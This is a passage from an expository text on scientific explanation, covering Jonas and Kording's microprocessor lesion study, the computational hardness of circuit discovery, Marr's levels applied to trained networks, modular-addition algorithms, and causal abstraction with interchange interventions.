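Their 2021 papers, though written before this criticism, contain a reply to it. They say we should expect differences wherever the network's task differs from the one evolution set. Networks learn from collections of labelled photographs, while primates have to get around in the world. On this view, the preference for texture is a sign of a problem with the training, not the approach. Geirhos and colleagues' own results give this some support, since increasing their networks' preference for shape also made the networks more accurate and robust.

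Crook and Kästner would provisionally accept that human vision, like the networks, builds complex features out of simpler ones and has specialised units, but they would reject the idea that it shares the networks' preference for texture. Researchers could then vary the architecture and the training, for example by adding feedback connections or removing the labels, and see which changes make the networks more like the brain.

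That approach seems sensible, but adopting it means accepting much of what Bowers and colleagues wanted. If researchers have to decide feature by feature what a network shares with the brain, a single score can't settle whether the network explains vision. Researchers also need pictures that distinguish between the possible explanations, and interventions on the brain like those that Sourmpis and colleagues used to test their networks.

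## What complete causal data leave unexplained

Experimenters can record and stimulate only a small part of a brain at once. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether missing data account for most of what neuroscientists can't explain. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old computer chip that engineers understand completely, with no data missing, to see whether the methods would lead to what the engineers already knew.

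### Lazebnik's radio

They took the idea from *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, an essay about cell biology. In it, Lazebnik (2002) complained that research fields can stall while still producing thousands of papers, many of them contradictory or merely descriptive. His own field, programmed cell death, was producing about 10,000 a year. He imagined biologists trying to find out how a radio works by collecting many identical radios, sorting the parts by appearance, shooting the radios with metal particles and noting which damaged parts went with which faults.

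Removing a radio's parts one at a time might reveal that it goes silent without a certain wire. This would help little with a radio that is out of tune, since no part of it is missing or broken. Lazebnik's test of whether someone understood a system was whether they could repair it, and he thought biologists needed a more exact and quantitative language to pass that test.

### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

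Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early video game console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. Because every transistor follows this rule, the wiring diagram was enough to build a simulation that runs real games.

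The "behaviours" were three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick. Each game started up and ran for ten simulated seconds.

Engineering students learn to describe how such a chip works in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods of neuroscience would point towards this description.

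### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

They first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of forcing the transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| Only one game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

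Forcing on one of the 186 transistors could stop only *Donkey Kong* even if that transistor has no function specific to the game. Suppose that forcing it on makes the adder lose the carry from the lowest binary digit. The chip then adds 5 and 3 (101 and 11 in binary) and gets 110, which is 6. It still adds 4 and 2 correctly, because that sum has no carries. If *Donkey Kong* needs 5 + 3 before its first frame and the other two games only need sums like 4 + 2, only *Donkey Kong* will fail.

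The claim that *Donkey Kong* depends on this transistor is causally true and correctly answers one of Woodward's what-if questions, but it is misleading as an explanation because it suggests that the chip has a part for *Donkey Kong*. A programmer could end the dependence by rewriting one line of the game, without changing the chip, and a fourth game might need the same carry. Saying that the transistor helps carry from the lowest digit explains the same failure and also predicts which other programs will fail without it. We learn even less about what a transistor does when every game needs it, just as we don't learn that the heart is an organ of speech from the fact that people stop speaking when it stops. This is the case for 1,560 of the transistors.

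The kind of damage matters too. If the tally network's overlap unit is stuck at 0, the output is wrong only when both inputs are on. If the unit is stuck at 1, the output is the tally minus 2, which is right only when both inputs are on. Someone who treated the four input combinations as four behaviours would draw opposite conclusions from the two kinds of damage about what the unit is for. Jonas and Kording only forced transistors on, so forcing them off might have produced a different set of "Donkey Kong transistors".

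### Recording from the whole chip

The other analyses mostly looked for patterns in the chip's undisturbed activity. In one, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and compared the transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, as cells in the visual cortex are to orientation. But none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

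An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor in the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. Some of these groups have different jobs, such as storing information, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, although the rhythms are by-products of the computation.

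Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns that rise and fall over time. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method therefore found real variables, but it didn't show what the chip does with them.

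### Missing data or missing hypotheses?

Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain with current methods. Their results only partly support this. Most of their analyses, including tuning and Granger causality, involve no interventions, so we can infer little from their failure about whether *causal* data are enough.

The wiring diagram and the rule for how a transistor behaves were enough to run the games and to predict the effect of any damage. But these causal data didn't describe what groups of transistors do.

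The choice of behaviours explains much of the trouble. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and "no first frame" is a crude measure of what went wrong. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Suppose it repeatedly added 5 and 3, and a damaged transistor made the third binary digit from the right of every answer 1. The chip would give 12 instead of 8, but it would still get 4 + 2 right because that digit of 6 is already 1. The experimenter could infer from an error of exactly 4 which digit the transistor serves, but could not infer this from a game that failed to start.

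But only someone who suspected that the chip adds would run this experiment. Jonas and Kording also say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contains them. Such a search requires a hypothesis about what the voltages stand for. For example, a gate's output might be low only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, the gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. If low voltage means 1, the same gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. One can't settle which it is by measuring the gate more precisely, only by finding out how the rest of the machine uses the signal.

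So the experiment counts more against damaging parts without a functional hypothesis than against causal data in general. This distinction is of limited help to neuroscientists, who often can't get a brain to perform one operation at a time and don't know which operations to look for. Jonas and Kording also didn't run the better experiment, so it remains unclear how much of the engineers' description it would have recovered.

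The chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and can sometimes compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires care. But many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so they are a weak defence of the methods that failed on it.

### Full access to artificial networks

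Artificial networks are as accessible as the simulated chip. Chris Olah, who studies their internal workings, listed the advantages over neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021):

- Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise.
- They have the exact strength of every connection, which a connectome usually doesn't give.
- Convolutional networks reuse their filters, so there are far fewer different units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1.
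- Starting from random noise, researchers can adjust a picture until it strongly activates a chosen unit. This helps to show whether the unit detects a dog's whole head or just an ear.
- They can silence units or edit connections. In one study, removing certain units made trees disappear from the pictures a network generated. In another, it blinded a game-playing network to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact.
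- Everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that a particular unit in InceptionV1 detects cars.

He adds that no animal has to suffer for the research.

Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages too. With full access, researchers no longer have to leave out detail for lack of evidence, but access alone doesn't show them what to look for. The made-to-order pictures are an exception, because they can suggest functions a researcher hadn't thought of.

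Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using this access to find out which of neuroscience's methods work. She grades each method by its results on a given network. The lowest grade is for results that make no sense, the next is for results that offer some intuition, and the third is for results that suggest a specific new experiment. A method gets the top grade only if that experiment confirms what the method suggested.

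Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits despite visual noise. Researchers can use demixed PCA to look for patterns of activity that vary only with the digit or only with the noise. If they find them, they can erase the noise patterns and check whether the network recognises digits better.

Lindsay prefers artificial networks to the microprocessor partly because they are more like brains. She also thinks it helps that nobody knows in advance how the networks work, since people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. And when an explanation of a network fails, researchers can't blame inputs from a region they didn't record.

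Such work has already cast doubt on neuroscientists' interest in how strongly single units prefer particular stimuli. In several studies of artificial networks, the strength of these preferences mattered much less to performance than that interest would suggest, and strong preferences sometimes went with worse performance.

But her grading depends on choosing a good confirming experiment. Someone could "confirm" the finding about the Donkey Kong transistor by damaging the same transistor in a second chip. A better test would use a program that was not used in the original analysis.

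### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Researchers without a hypothesis could have a computer search a network for a small set of neurons that produces the behaviour by itself. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that no fast method can find the smallest such set in every network, assuming P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

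The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The question is whether some circuit of at most a given size, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network, either for one input (the local version) or for all possible inputs (the global version).

Testing one candidate circuit on one input takes only a single run. But a network of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and one of 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰. These numbers alone don't make the problem hard, since a shortcut might avoid testing every subset. The proof shows that any general shortcut would also work for finding k people in a crowd who all know one another, a problem for which almost no computer scientist expects a shortcut.

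Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any such crowd into a network. It has as many neurons as there are people and acquainted pairs, plus two. They choose the weights so that a circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons is sufficient if and only if k of the people all know one another. With four people and five acquainted pairs, the network has 11 neurons. It has a sufficient circuit of 8 neurons exactly when three of the people all know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore be a fast way to find groups of mutual acquaintances.

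Finding an approximately smallest circuit is also hard. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can get arbitrarily close in percentage terms. The proofs leave open weaker guarantees, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary. Under similar conjectures, they also rule out fast methods that fail in only a small number of cases.

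Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended these results to other searches. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or one that can produce a chosen output through interchange interventions. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't generally make it easier. The global version of the original problem is even harder, which may partly explain why circuits that match a network on test data often fail on other inputs.

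Brains raise similar problems. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proved an even stronger hardness result for a circuit-finding problem in an abstract model of biological circuits. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) argues that the computational difficulty would remain even if neuroscientists overcame their practical obstacles.

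### What can still be found

Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier goal, a "quasi-minimal" circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that it is known to need. A computer can find one for a single input by listing the neurons and removing them from the top. The network gives the right output with none removed but not with all removed (otherwise there would be nothing to explain), so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. By repeatedly halving the list, the computer can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, which may still contain many that it doesn't need.

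Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to show how different a circuit that merely works can be from the smallest one. Their network has two inputs, here called A and B, and six parts:

- Part 1 copies B.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy A.
- Parts 4 and 5 both report whether exactly one of A and B is on.
- Part 6 is always off.

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are on. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals B. Part 1 is enough by itself to produce this output. Parts 2 and 4 are also enough without part 1, because B can be worked out from A and whether exactly one input is on. But removing any one of the first five parts makes the output wrong for some input, so a complete set of single lesions would make all five look essential.

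Hadad and colleagues then found circuits in standard image-recognition models using software that proves facts about networks. They could guarantee that these circuits agreed with the whole network, within a set tolerance, over continuous ranges of inputs. For circuits they found by testing samples, tiny changes to a picture could break the agreement. The hardness proofs therefore don't prevent strong guarantees for particular networks, but these guarantees don't ensure that a circuit is the smallest possible.

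Worst-case results may also have little bearing on typical networks. The proofs use networks with weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and gradient descent may rarely produce similar ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree and the circuits they find often fail to match the network. They are more hopeful about translating the local problem into a well-studied logic problem that software solves reasonably well in practice, despite the same worst-case hardness.

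In large language models, researchers mostly use methods that are fast but don't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that needs an amount of computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the network.

A functional hypothesis can narrow the search, just as knowing about adders would have helped with the chip. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a search that starts from a specified algorithm can't discover one that nobody has specified. Different ways of analysing the same behaviour can also produce different circuits. And Adolfi and colleagues note that finding good theories from the top down faces similar computational barriers.

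The smallest circuit can leave out something that matters. In the six-part network, the smallest circuit is part 1 alone. This explains why the output equals B when the network is intact, but not why removing part 2 makes the output wrong whenever A is on.

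## Marr's levels in a trained artificial network

Knowing what a network does can narrow the search for the parts that do it, and many researchers use Marr's three levels to organise that knowledge. The levels fit a cash register neatly because its designer chose the function, the procedure and the parts. People choose an artificial network's training objective, architecture and data, but gradient descent produces the procedure. Researchers therefore disagree about what belongs at each level.

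### What the levels describe

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) apply the levels mainly to how a system learns. One of their examples is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which repeatedly adjusts estimates of the reward each action will lead to. The implementation level covers the software, including the neural network's architecture and the optimiser, which updates the weights.

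Distinguishing Marr's levels helps to clarify some arguments. Critics have complained that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. They might mean that it has the wrong goal, since it only has to score points, or that its network is a poor way to represent objects. Changing the network would address only the complaint about representation.

But the scheme leaves out much of what we'd want to know about a trained network. Suppose two copies of DQN play equally well, but one tracks the ball and the other has memorised sequences of moves. The scheme describes them identically because they have the same goal, learning method and architecture. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* makes this kind of objection and applies the levels to the trained network instead. It divides the algorithmic level into studying what a network's activations represent and studying which operations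 the network performs on them. Without such research, we can only say that the representations are the activations and the algorithm is to run the network, which is true of every network.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the levels to sort methods and claims. Suppose a language model completes sentences with the right form of the verb. The claim that it can do this is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks a matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural is about implementation. Behavioural tests can establish that the model has the ability, but showing which neurons are responsible requires looking inside it.

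Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, have a similar aim but use four levels. They illustrate these with factual recall:

- The computational problem is to take a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and return the missing item, "Paris".
- One possible algorithm raises the scores of items associated with the subject, the relation and the pair, adds up the scores and picks the highest. If "France" gives 2 points each to "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" gives 1 point each to "Paris" and "London", then "Paris" wins with 3 even before the pair adds anything.
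- The primitives are the basic operations that the algorithm uses. Here the candidate is a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern such as "France" and a "value" supplies the associated items.
- The implementation is whatever part of the network contains these memories.

The separate level for primitives makes it harder to mistake finding a part for explaining what it does. Vilas and colleagues discuss work that located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model. Hase and colleagues later found that knowing where facts were located didn't reliably show where to edit them. The earlier work had no step-by-step account of recall, and Vilas and colleagues suggest that this gap may have led researchers to misjudge what those layers do.

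### Is an attention head part of the algorithm?

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's attention heads pass information between tokens, and the text affects how much each token contributes. Some heads, known as induction heads, help a model continue repeated text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a circuit containing such heads can match "Durs" to its earlier occurrence and raise the score of the token that came next, "ley".

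*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* discusses circuits of attention heads under algorithms, whereas He and colleagues list attention heads under implementation, alongside neurons and weights. Vilas and colleagues also put heads under implementation, because "attention head" is a term from the model's design. In Hamrick and Mohamed's scheme, heads belong to the architecture, which they place at the implementation level when discussing DQN and at the algorithmic level when discussing a convolutional network on its own.

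Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate a component from the operation it performs. A head is a component, with particular weights in a particular layer. "Find an earlier copy of this token and repeat what followed it" is a step in an algorithm, and other components could perform it. Similarly, a wheel in a cash register is part of the implementation, while carrying the 1 is part of the algorithm. The term "induction head" makes this difference easy to miss because, like "pump", it names a component by what it does.

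The two claims also need different evidence. If removing a head stops the model from continuing repeated text, the head matters, but its removal doesn't show which operation it performs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes a more specific test called patching, or an interchange intervention. Researchers record the circuit's output on the Dursley text and insert it while the model processes "Thus, the argument must be val". The model would normally continue with "id". If the circuit's output encodes which token to repeat, the model should continue with "ley" instead.

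### Is the implementation the weights or the chip?

He and colleagues place a network's weights at the level of implementation. Hamrick and Mohamed, analysing the convolutional network, instead place the chip at that level, since engineers can run the same network on different kinds of processor. Both answers can be right, because Marr's questions apply again at each level of organisation, as they did to the small adder inside the cash register. The chip carries out the arithmetic of the units and weights, which in turn carry out the learned algorithm.

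If we want to know how a network adds two numbers, the implementation is the weights and units. The same weights give practically the same answers on different chips, so the explanation can leave the chip out. The chip matters for questions about speed, energy use or rounding errors.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, write that neural networks "blur the line" between the algorithmic and implementation levels. This is partly because a network has no program separate from its weights, which determine both the steps of the computation and which units carry them out. But the two levels are still distinct, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights without changing the algorithm.

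### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a good test of Marr's levels because researchers know exactly which function the network has to compute. In addition modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again at 0, so 3 + 5 = 1. A programmer would probably add the numbers and subtract 7 if the total was 7 or more. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned modular addition and found that they used a very different method, which involved turning the numbers into angles.

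For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the simplest version works like this:

1. Space the seven numbers evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. The number 3 is then at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5.
2. Add the angles. The total is 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°. Since the network has only cosines and sines, it needs the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. This gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. A similar formula gives the sine, 0.78.
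3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The answer 1 is at 51.4°, so its score is cos 0° = 1. The answers 0 and 2 get 0.62, 3 and 6 get −0.22, and 4 and 5 get −0.90. The output therefore peaks at 1.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes an output layer whose sets of weights, one for each possible answer, lie on a circle in the same order as the input numbers. This arrangement makes the last step easy because multiplying the matching coordinates of two points on such circles and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them, up to a constant factor.

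With more numbers, the winning margin shrinks. In addition modulo 59, neighbouring numbers are only 6.1° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the runners-up score 0.994. Real networks use several frequencies, going around the circle at a different speed for each. At frequency 2 in the example above, each number is 102.9° from the next. The answer 1 still scores 1, but 0 and 2 now score −0.22. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0.40 for the runners-up, so the margin grows from 0.38 to 1.60.

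In Marr's terms, addition modulo 7 is the function, turning numbers into angles and adding the angles is the algorithm, and the weights and units are the implementation. Researchers knew the function before they looked inside a network, but they could infer little about the algorithm from it.

### The clock and the pizza

Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that different networks use different algorithms for this task. They called the method above the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza". Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) describe the difference in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. Both methods first turn the numbers into points on a circle. The clock then adds the points' angles, which requires multiplication, while the pizza just adds their coordinates.

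For 3 and 5, adding the coordinates gives (−1.12, −0.54). This point lies at an angle of 205.7°, halfway between the two original angles. Later layers have to double that angle, which gives 411.4°, or 51.4° after subtracting a full turn, so the answer is again 1.

The networks' designs gave a reason to expect the difference. One design let the network learn how much attention to give each input, so it could multiply one quantity by another. The other kept the attention fixed, so the attention stage could only add the inputs together.

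The pizza's sum also varies in length. Four pairs of numbers add up to 1 modulo 7:

| Numbers | Steps apart on the circle | Length after clock step | Length after pizza step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 |

A pizza network's signal is weaker when the input numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested whether a network's scores depended on the distance between its inputs. The clock and the pizza compute the same function if only the winning answer counts as the output, but different functions if the scores count too. Any claim that two algorithms compute the same function depends on a decision about what counts as the output.

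The clock and pizza algorithms show why a complete description at the computational level doesn't determine the description at the algorithmic level. Both are correct ways to add modulo 7, so we can't tell from a network's right answers alone which one it uses. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that some of Zhong and colleagues' networks even seemed to run both algorithms at once.

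### Did the networks use one algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a more recent paper, disputes that the trained networks differed in this way. It reports that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how several remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

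The networks added modulo 59, which is prime, so they couldn't split the task into exact remainders like these. But a neuron with frequency 15 completes 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, or one about every 3.93 numbers. If it responds strongly to one number, it also responds strongly to numbers 4 away, so it gives a rough version of the remainder after division by 4. The network singles out one answer by combining several frequencies.

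This finding is compatible with a difference between the clock and the pizza, because the approximate theorem describes how a network combines frequencies, while the clock and the pizza are methods for handling one frequency. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm at a coarse grain but differ at a finer one.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the networks match at the finer grain too. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each supposed type, and examined the signals reaching the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks the pairs of inputs filled a disc, as the pizza method predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. If attention had already added the angles, all the pairs would have fallen on a ring. The supposed clock network also responded most strongly when its two inputs were close together,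 which was meant to identify a pizza network.

They also prove that the clock representation can't occur at this stage under certain assumptions, mainly that each neuron receives the sum of one wave that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. The proof depends mainly on this assumption because the clock needs products of the two waves, and a sum contains none. The proof is therefore only as convincing as the evidence that neurons in trained networks behave this way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report such evidence from hundreds of circuits and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

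They did find a different representation in networks that receive the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of added together. The first layer of these networks keeps all four coordinates, which form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. The two representations are closely related, because adding the matching coordinates turns the torus into the pizza's disc.

If this analysis is right, Zhong and colleagues' networks are no longer a good example of training that leads to two very different algorithms. The point about levels still holds, because the clock would be a correct way to add, and researchers could only find out that the networks didn't use it by looking inside them. But the result gives some support to the hope that networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar solutions.

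### Does interpretability neglect the computational level?

He and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation, with some work on algorithms, and have paid too little attention to the computational level. They give the example of researchers looking for the circuits that make a language model deceive people. To do that well, the researchers first need to define lying for such a system, find out when it happens and work out what purpose it serves. Otherwise they might find a circuit for writing fiction and mistake it for a circuit for lying.

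Vilas and colleagues also worry about confusing a behaviour with the capacity behind it. A network that separates cats and dogs from inanimate objects may seem to have a general concept of an animal, but it could be relying on the backgrounds of the pictures. If so, someone looking for its "animal circuit" would be trying to explain a capacity the network doesn't have.

One could argue that we already know the computational level, because engineers wrote down the training objective. Ku and colleagues start from this idea, and it has had some success. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, so we might expect it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, a 2023 model. When they asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30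 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. The number 30 is probably more common in text. It correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

But the objective applies to the whole model and doesn't specify what each part is for. He and colleagues accept that large networks have abilities that go well beyond a description of their training task. They compare this to evolution, whose only objective, in a sense, is to produce more offspring, although biologists still need to study memory and vision separately. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar observation about learning in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that the difficulty comes from how these interact.

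A vague description of the objective can even be misleading. *Beyond Neural Collapse* points out that networks trained on modular addition arrange the 59 possible answers on a two-dimensional circle, which makes sense because the answers are numbers in a cycle. If we described the task only as sorting pairs of numbers into 59 classes, a theory of classification called neural collapse would predict that the network spreads the classes evenly over 58 dimensions. A good computational description therefore has to include the structure of the task as well as the fact that training penalises wrong answers.

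He and colleagues' complaint is therefore fair, but answering it takes computational explanations of a model's parts as well as its training objective. The function of induction heads, for example, is to predict that what followed a token before will follow it again. This is useful because names and phrases tend to recur in text, and we would expect such heads to be of little use in a model trained on text without repetition. This explanation covers both what the heads do and why, as Marr's computational level requires. However, nobody deduced it from the objective of predicting the next token. Researchers found the circuit by analyzing the components of small models, which is the opposite of the order Marr recommended.

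## Causal abstraction: when a network implements an algorithm

Right answers alone don't show which algorithm a network uses, as the tally and difference networks showed, so anyone proposing an algorithm also has to check it against the network's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a test based on interventions. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing parts of the network has the same effects as changing the matching steps of the algorithm. The test relies on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one.

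### An algorithm and a network for the same task

In the theory of causal abstraction, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An algorithm can be treated as a causal model whose variables are its steps. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and rules determined by its weights.

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. Two diamonds and two smiling faces should get "yes", and so should a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. If only one of the pairs matches, the answer is "no". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. If each object is a 0 or a 1, the obvious algorithm is:

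- B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two objects are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so the answer is "no". If an intervention had set B₁ to 1, the answer would have been "yes".

The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and every unit turns negative totals into 0. It works like this:

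1. Units 1 and 2 compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. At most one of them is above 0, so their sum is d₁, the size of the difference within the first pair. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair, which gives d₂.
2. The four units in the next layer compute d₁ − d₂, d₂ − d₁, d₁ and d₂.
3. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others. Its total is |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂). An output of 0 means "yes", and anything higher means "no".

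| Input | d₁ | d₂ | Total at the output unit | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

(The paper prints the last two output weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. The input in the bottom row would then give 1.98, which means "no", so the example only works if they are −0.99.)

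With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would also work if those two weights were 0, but they matter for other numbers. The pairs in (3, 1, 5, 4) differ by 2 and by 1, so without the negative weights the output would be 1, which means "no", even though both pairs are unequal. With the negative weights, the total is 1 − 2.97, and the network correctly outputs "yes".

### Intervening and translating

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need to translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. B₁ is 1 if units 1 and 2 have the same activation, which happens only when both are 0. B₂ depends on units 3 and 4 in the same way, and C is 1 if the output is 0. The translation ignores the second layer.

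The translation has to work for interventions as well as for ordinary runs. In an *exact transformation*, one map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(run(network with i)) = run(algorithm with ω(i))

For a network to implement an algorithm, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

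Suppose the network's input is (1, 0, 1, 1), so units 1 and 2 have activations 1 and 0, and the output is 0.01. An interchange intervention then gives units 1 and 2 the activations they have on (1, 1, 1, 1), which are both 0. All four units in the first layer are now 0, so the output becomes 0, which means "yes". In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets B₁ to 1. B₂ is already 1, so the algorithm also outputs "yes".

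This translation is a *constructive abstraction*, an exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables and the groups don't overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that three operations are enough to build any translation of this kind: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Here we drop the second layer, merge units 1 and 2 into B₁, and merge the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the value "unequal".

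Merging those two values discards information about which object in the pair was larger. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves the output at 0.01, so this loss is harmless. Interchange interventions can therefore test which details are relevant, a question that mechanists and their critics mostly argue about case by case.

The algorithm by itself is a functional analysis of the task. With the translation added, it also meets the mechanists' 3M requirement, although the algorithm is no more detailed than before. The translation specifies where the network carries out each step.

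### Approximate abstraction

Suppose we hypothesize that unit 1 alone stores whether the first pair is equal. On the pair (0, 1), unit 1 is 0. Setting unit 1 to that value while the network processes (1, 0, 1, 1) makes the answer "yes". But (0, 1) is an unequal pair, so the algorithm predicts "no", and the hypothesis fails this test.

There are 16 ways to combine a first pair from the original input with a first pair from the other input, and the network gives the answer this hypothesis predicts in 11 of them. This proportion, 69%, is the hypothesis's *interchange intervention accuracy*. The hypothesis that units 1 and 2 store the comparison together scores 100%.

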